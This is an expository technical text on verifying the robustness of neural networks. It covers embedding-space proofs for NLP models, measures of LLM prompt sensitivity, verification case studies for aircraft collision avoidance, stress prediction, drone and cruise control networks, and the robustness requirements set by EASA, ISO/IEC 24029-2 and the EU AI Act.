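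Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the weakness of this approach the *embedding gap*. There are only finitely many sentences of a given length, while a ball contains infinitely many points, so almost none of the points in a verified ball correspond to a sentence. The proof holds for every point in the ball, but the original sentence may be the only one it covers. Larger balls contain more sentences, but verification fails on them more often.

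Their alternative builds the region from sentences:

1. Take a sentence and produce many rewordings of it, by changing characters, words or the whole sentence.
2. Calculate the embedding of each one.
3. Enclose all these points in a box, rotated to fit them closely.
4. Ask a verifier whether the network gives every point in the box the same class.

The smallest region without dents that contains all the points is their convex hull, but calculating it takes too long in so many dimensions. The boxes were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain new rewordings, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Training the network against PGD attacks inside the boxes made more of them verifiable.

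A box can also contain the embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. One task was to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding of the second sentence lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for it. This is the textual counterpart of an invariance-based example, and Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting the frequency of such *embedding errors* as well as the share of verified regions.

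People can check the rewordings before anyone builds a region from them. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), which tests reading comprehension, two annotators try to answer each question from the altered text, and a third judges cases where they disagree. Annotators can check individual sentences this way, but they can't read the region that the proof covers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the general gap between a requirement about objects in the world and a proof about vectors, which are connected by an unverified function.

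### Rewording a prompt

Large language models answer a written *prompt*, and studies of their *prompt sensitivity* change the wording or layout of a prompt while trying to keep its meaning. Most of these studies test a list of prompts instead of proving anything about a region. They use several measures:

- **Spread** is the difference between a model's best and worst scores over a set of prompt formats. FormatSpread, a 2024 method, varies only things like separators, capital letters and spacing.
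- **Output consistency**, as *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) defines it, is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer under every template tested.
- **Interaction-based sensitivity**, from the same paper, compares how combinations of parts of the input affect the output before and after the change. It can register a difference even when the final answer stays the same.
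- **Worst-prompt performance** is the score with the least favourable of several equivalent wordings.

Spread can be zero even when consistency is low. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 60 correctly in one format and questions 41 to 100 correctly in another. Its accuracy is 60% both times, so the spread is zero, but its answers to at least 80 of the 100 questions have changed. A model that always answers "A" is perfectly consistent, as is any constant network.

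The reported effects are large. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a spread of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a score of 9.38% for Llama-2-70B-chat with its worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with the best one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that trivial variations can change a model's answers more than 70% of the time. Most of these figures are extremes, and several come from older models, so they are poor estimates for the strongest models of late 2026.

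Higher scores don't guarantee stability, though. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that, in its tests, even high-performing open models did much worse with their worst prompts, which were hard to predict. The interaction study tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators. Its new measure agreed well with output consistency, and no single factor explained the differences between models.

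*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) comes closest to a sensitivity bound. It derives an upper limit on the difference in an output's log probability between two prompts with the same meaning, based on the difference between the model's internal states for them. The limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But a low value for one pair of prompts doesn't limit the effect of another rewording. No single constant covers all possible inputs to a standard transformer, because attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

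| Measure | What it covers | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for a ball or box of embeddings | Every vector in the region | Formal property |
| Limit on log probabilities | The two prompts compared | Inequality for one pair |
| Output consistency, interaction-based sensitivity | The questions and templates tested | Average over samples |
| Spread | The formats tested | Worst case over a list, calculated from average scores |

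Because text is discrete, testing can sometimes prove whether a model's answer stays the same under every permitted change. If the only permitted changes are five templates and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, five runs are enough to prove this for one question. But the number of versions soon becomes too large to test. Ten formatting choices with three options each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of every question.

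Stability is also the wrong goal when the rewording changes the right answer. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests whether a model gives the same answer when a comparison is phrased differently, and whether it stays accurate when the question asks for the smaller of two things instead of the larger. In the second test, a model that ignored the changed word would give the same answer and be wrong. *From Prompts to Constructs* lists a similar failure among "seemingly trivial" alterations. In a test of whether a model can track what a character believes, researchers replaced an opaque container with a transparent one. That changes one word of the story, but the character can now see what is inside, so the correct answer changes.

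## Engineering cases and what standards require

When inputs are distances, speeds or loads, engineers can often work out the right output from physics or an older system instead of asking people what they see. The tolerances ε and δ then have units, as with the robot arm, whose predictions were in metres.

### Collision avoidance in feet and radians

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft in feet, two angles in radians and two speeds in feet per second. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the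 left or right. The system selects the advice with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* reports checks of ten requirements on these networks, including the following:

| Requirement | Region | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | Other aircraft at least 55,948 feet away and flying at most 60 ft/s, own speed at least 1,145 ft/s | 41 networks proved, 4 unsolved |
| "Clear" never has the worst score | The same | 1 proved, 35 violated |
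| The advice is never "clear" | Other aircraft approaching head-on, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead | 42 proved |
| After "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | Large vertical separation, with limits on angles and speeds | 1 violated |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away, and the requirement was too strict for that case. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also found, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

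Engineers chose these regions for their meaning in flight, and each input has its own limits. *Reluplex* also tests whether one network's advice stays the same around five arbitrary points, using the same L∞ radius for every input. The advice stayed the same within 0.1 of three points. Around the other two, it stayed the same within 0.025 but not within 0.05. The paper gives no units for the radius. If it is a fraction of each input's full range, 0.05 allows simultaneous changes of about 3,000 feet, 18 degrees, and 55 to 60 feet per second, a combination of tolerances that an engineer would be unlikely to choose.

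### Checking every entry of a table

The table contains the correct advice for every point on a grid, so a developer can check a network against every entry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for HCAS and VCAS, simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. They trained networks on the whole table and stored every point that a network got wrong in a smaller table, which the system checks first. Held-out accuracy has no role here because the networks only have to reproduce the training points.

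The HCAS networks were correct at 99.65% of about 2.2 million points, and the VCAS networks at 97.77% of about 36 million. The smaller tables therefore hold roughly 7,500 and 800,000 exceptions. With these exceptions included, both systems match the original table at every grid point.

The system rounds inputs that fall between grid points to the nearest point. In HCAS, neighbouring points are 9 degrees apart in bearing and, at long range, up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. The comparison shows only that the advice is right at the grid points, although Christensen and colleagues count it as evidence of stability. The advice can still change abruptly halfway between two points, and the comparison does not test whether advice for the rounded inputs suits the aircraft's actual position.

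An earlier design by Damour and colleagues (2021) covered continuous regions. They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to look for disagreement with the table anywhere inside each box. Agreement throughout each box is a stronger requirement, but they checked it only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

### Safe regions from clusters of training data

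Most projects have only scattered examples instead of a complete table. SAFESCAD, a project on cars that share control with a driver, used a network to predict whether the driver would react slowly, at medium speed or fast. In guidance from the project, Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, recommend a method from *DeepSafe* (2017) that builds each region from several examples:

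1. Divide the training inputs into clusters until each cluster contains only one label.
2. Calculate the centre of each cluster, which is the average of its inputs.
3. Use a verifier to find how far from the centre the network keeps giving the cluster's label.
4. Save the ball with that radius as a safe region.

For example, suppose a cluster consists of the training inputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all with label 0, so its centre is 0.2. Network A predicts class 0 for every input below 0.5, so its safe region extends almost 0.3 from the centre and contains the whole cluster. Network C's spike limits the radius to just under 0.05, so its safe region contains only one of the three inputs.

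Grese and Pasareanu expect such regions to be larger than balls around single inputs. They suggest that a car could check while driving whether a new input lies in one. The guidance doesn't report the regions' radii or the share of inputs they cover, so it proposes a method without showing how well it works. The required label is also an assumption, because the centre is an average and may have no real example near it.

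The guidance includes two narrower requirements. One only rules out a particular error, such as predicting "slow" for a fast driver. Predicting "fast" for a slow driver seems more dangerous, because the car might hand over control too late. The other requirement, which the guidance calls sensitivity, concerns the smallest change to a single input that alters the prediction. This change is measured in that input's own unit, which avoids combining different quantities in one distance.

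### Aircraft stress and tolerances in per cent

Airbus engineers used percentages for a network that predicts the stress on aircraft parts, which helps to plan maintenance. The network replaces slow simulations. It has 216 loads as inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU units each and 81 stresses as outputs. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, let every load vary by up to 5% of its value and require that each predicted stress fᵢ satisfies

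|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 · |fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

This is standard robustness with a δ that depends on the prediction, so a network that predicted half the true stress everywhere could still pass.

The team checked 1,000 test points in three stages. They searched for violations with PGD, used CROWN to try to verify the points where PGD found none, and ran a complete solver on the points that were still unresolved.

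| Passes through the training data | Violated | Proved by CROWN | Proved by the complete solver | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 442 | 554 | 4 | 17 seconds |
| 500 | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 seconds |

The complete solver alone took 267 and 1,091 seconds. Before it had formal tools, Airbus tested stability with random samples, which took a lot of computation and covered only part of the region. Longer training did not make these networks more stable, although Ducoffe and colleagues expect it to improve accuracy, at least until overfitting begins.

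The requirement itself may explain some of the failures. Suppose a stress equals one load minus another, and the loads are 100 and 80. The stress is 20, so the requirement allows it to change by at most 1. But if the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29. Even a perfect model would fail wherever large loads nearly cancel. The allowance also drops from 1 to about 0.5 as soon as the prediction exceeds 10, which helps explain why most violations occurred above that threshold. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

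*Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) also lists the requirement that the output of such networks should move in only one direction as certain inputs increase. Like a sensitivity bound, this requirement compares two unknown outputs.

### Controllers and weaker requirements

A controller's output changes the inputs it receives next, so engineers care most about the resulting motion. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a simulated drone a few centimetres long, modelled on a gliding seed. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass. Its network has six inputs describing position and motion, and only 11 hidden units. Ideally, the team would have proved that the drone eventually stays close to a straight target path from any starting state, but no available tool could do this, so they checked several simpler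 requirements.

One requirement is that if the drone is at least y\* above the path, the network must pitch it down. With ordinary training, this could be proved only for y\* of 46 or more, and the best of three other training methods reduced this to 27. For every network, the matching requirement for a drone below the path could be proved only for distances of 42 or more. Horizontal positions in the data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42, and Kessler and colleagues call such wide regions useless in practice.

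They also trained a network for Lipschitz robustness, but the verifier, Marabou, could not handle a formula that included the distance between inputs. They replaced the formula with a fixed limit on the change in output, which is standard robustness, and checked it only within balls of radius ε around training points. They set the limit at L\*/ε, where L\* is a number they varied. This is odd because the limit loosens as the ball shrinks, whereas a Lipschitz bound allows a change of at most Lε.

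The table shows the share of training points that passed for the robustly trained network. All inputs were scaled to between 0 and 1.

| ε | Limit of 0.1 | Limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | not tested |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 92.5% | 13.6% |

The pass rate is 23.9% with a limit of 0.01 at ε = 0.001 and 92.5% with a limit of 0.1 at ε = 0.01, although both limits allow an average slope of 10. Steepness alone is unlikely to explain this gap. The published code appears to compare the network's output with the recorded training output, which may explain it. If it does make that comparison, the check is a one-sided form of local safety, and most failures would reflect errors in fitting the labels rather than sensitivity.

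Another tool, CORA, combined each network with the equations of flight. It proved that after 20 seconds the drone with the robustly trained network would be within 2 units of the path, but it could not prove this for the drone with the ordinarily trained network. The proof covers starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29, with the other five starting values fixed. Some of these calculations took over eight hours. Kessler and colleagues caution that the two networks may also differ in how well they learned the task.

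Cruise control also needed a looser requirement. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained three networks to imitate a production controller. Each network takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the gap in metres, and outputs an acceleration. The researchers proved that all three keep the acceleration between −3 and 1 m/s². But none met the requirement never to speed up when the gap is too short, or the requirement never to slow down when it is long enough.

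At exactly the safe distance, the two requirements together allow only an acceleration of zero, so some tolerance is necessary. Demarchi and colleagues tried a tolerance of 20 metres and found that one network met the first requirement and another met the second, but none met both. That tolerance is large, since the safe distance never exceeds 80 metres in this test.

### Standards and rules

The engineers in these projects chose their own tolerances. For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the evidence it expects in a concept paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. Christensen and colleagues quote its main objectives:

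- Developers should evaluate the trained model on test data.
- They should verify its stability over the whole operating domain, including edge cases.
- They should verify its robustness in adverse conditions.
- They should provide numerical bounds on how well it generalises. The paper acknowledges that bounds from statistical learning theory are often too loose for large networks.

Held-out performance and stability are therefore separate objectives. The stability objective covers the whole domain, so checks around 1,000 test points or a set of training points, as in the Airbus and drone projects, would meet only part of it. The quoted objectives give no values for ε, δ or L. EASA (2026) says that the amount of evidence should depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system, so one set of values for all systems is unlikely. EASA published a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026.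 According to Christensen and colleagues, it keeps the stability and robustness objectives but renumbers them.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers four kinds of property:

- *Stability* concerns whether the output stays the same or close enough throughout a chosen domain.
- *Sensitivity* concerns how much the output varies when the inputs change.
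- *Relevance* concerns which inputs influence the result.
- *Reachability* concerns which outputs or states the system can reach from a given set of starting points.

The standard provides a method, and its users choose the domain and the numerical limits. A draft of the next part from ISO/IEC defines stability as unchanged output under specified changes to the input, but someone still has to specify those changes. For a network with continuous outputs, "unchanged" would literally mean δ = 0, which few useful networks could meet.

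Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and where appropriate, their security measures must address inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no ε, δ or L and does not require formal proof.

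Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Developers can find the dates currently in force in the latest consolidated text.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, the Act amends the EU's aviation law so that future aviation rules take its requirements into account. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for this purpose.
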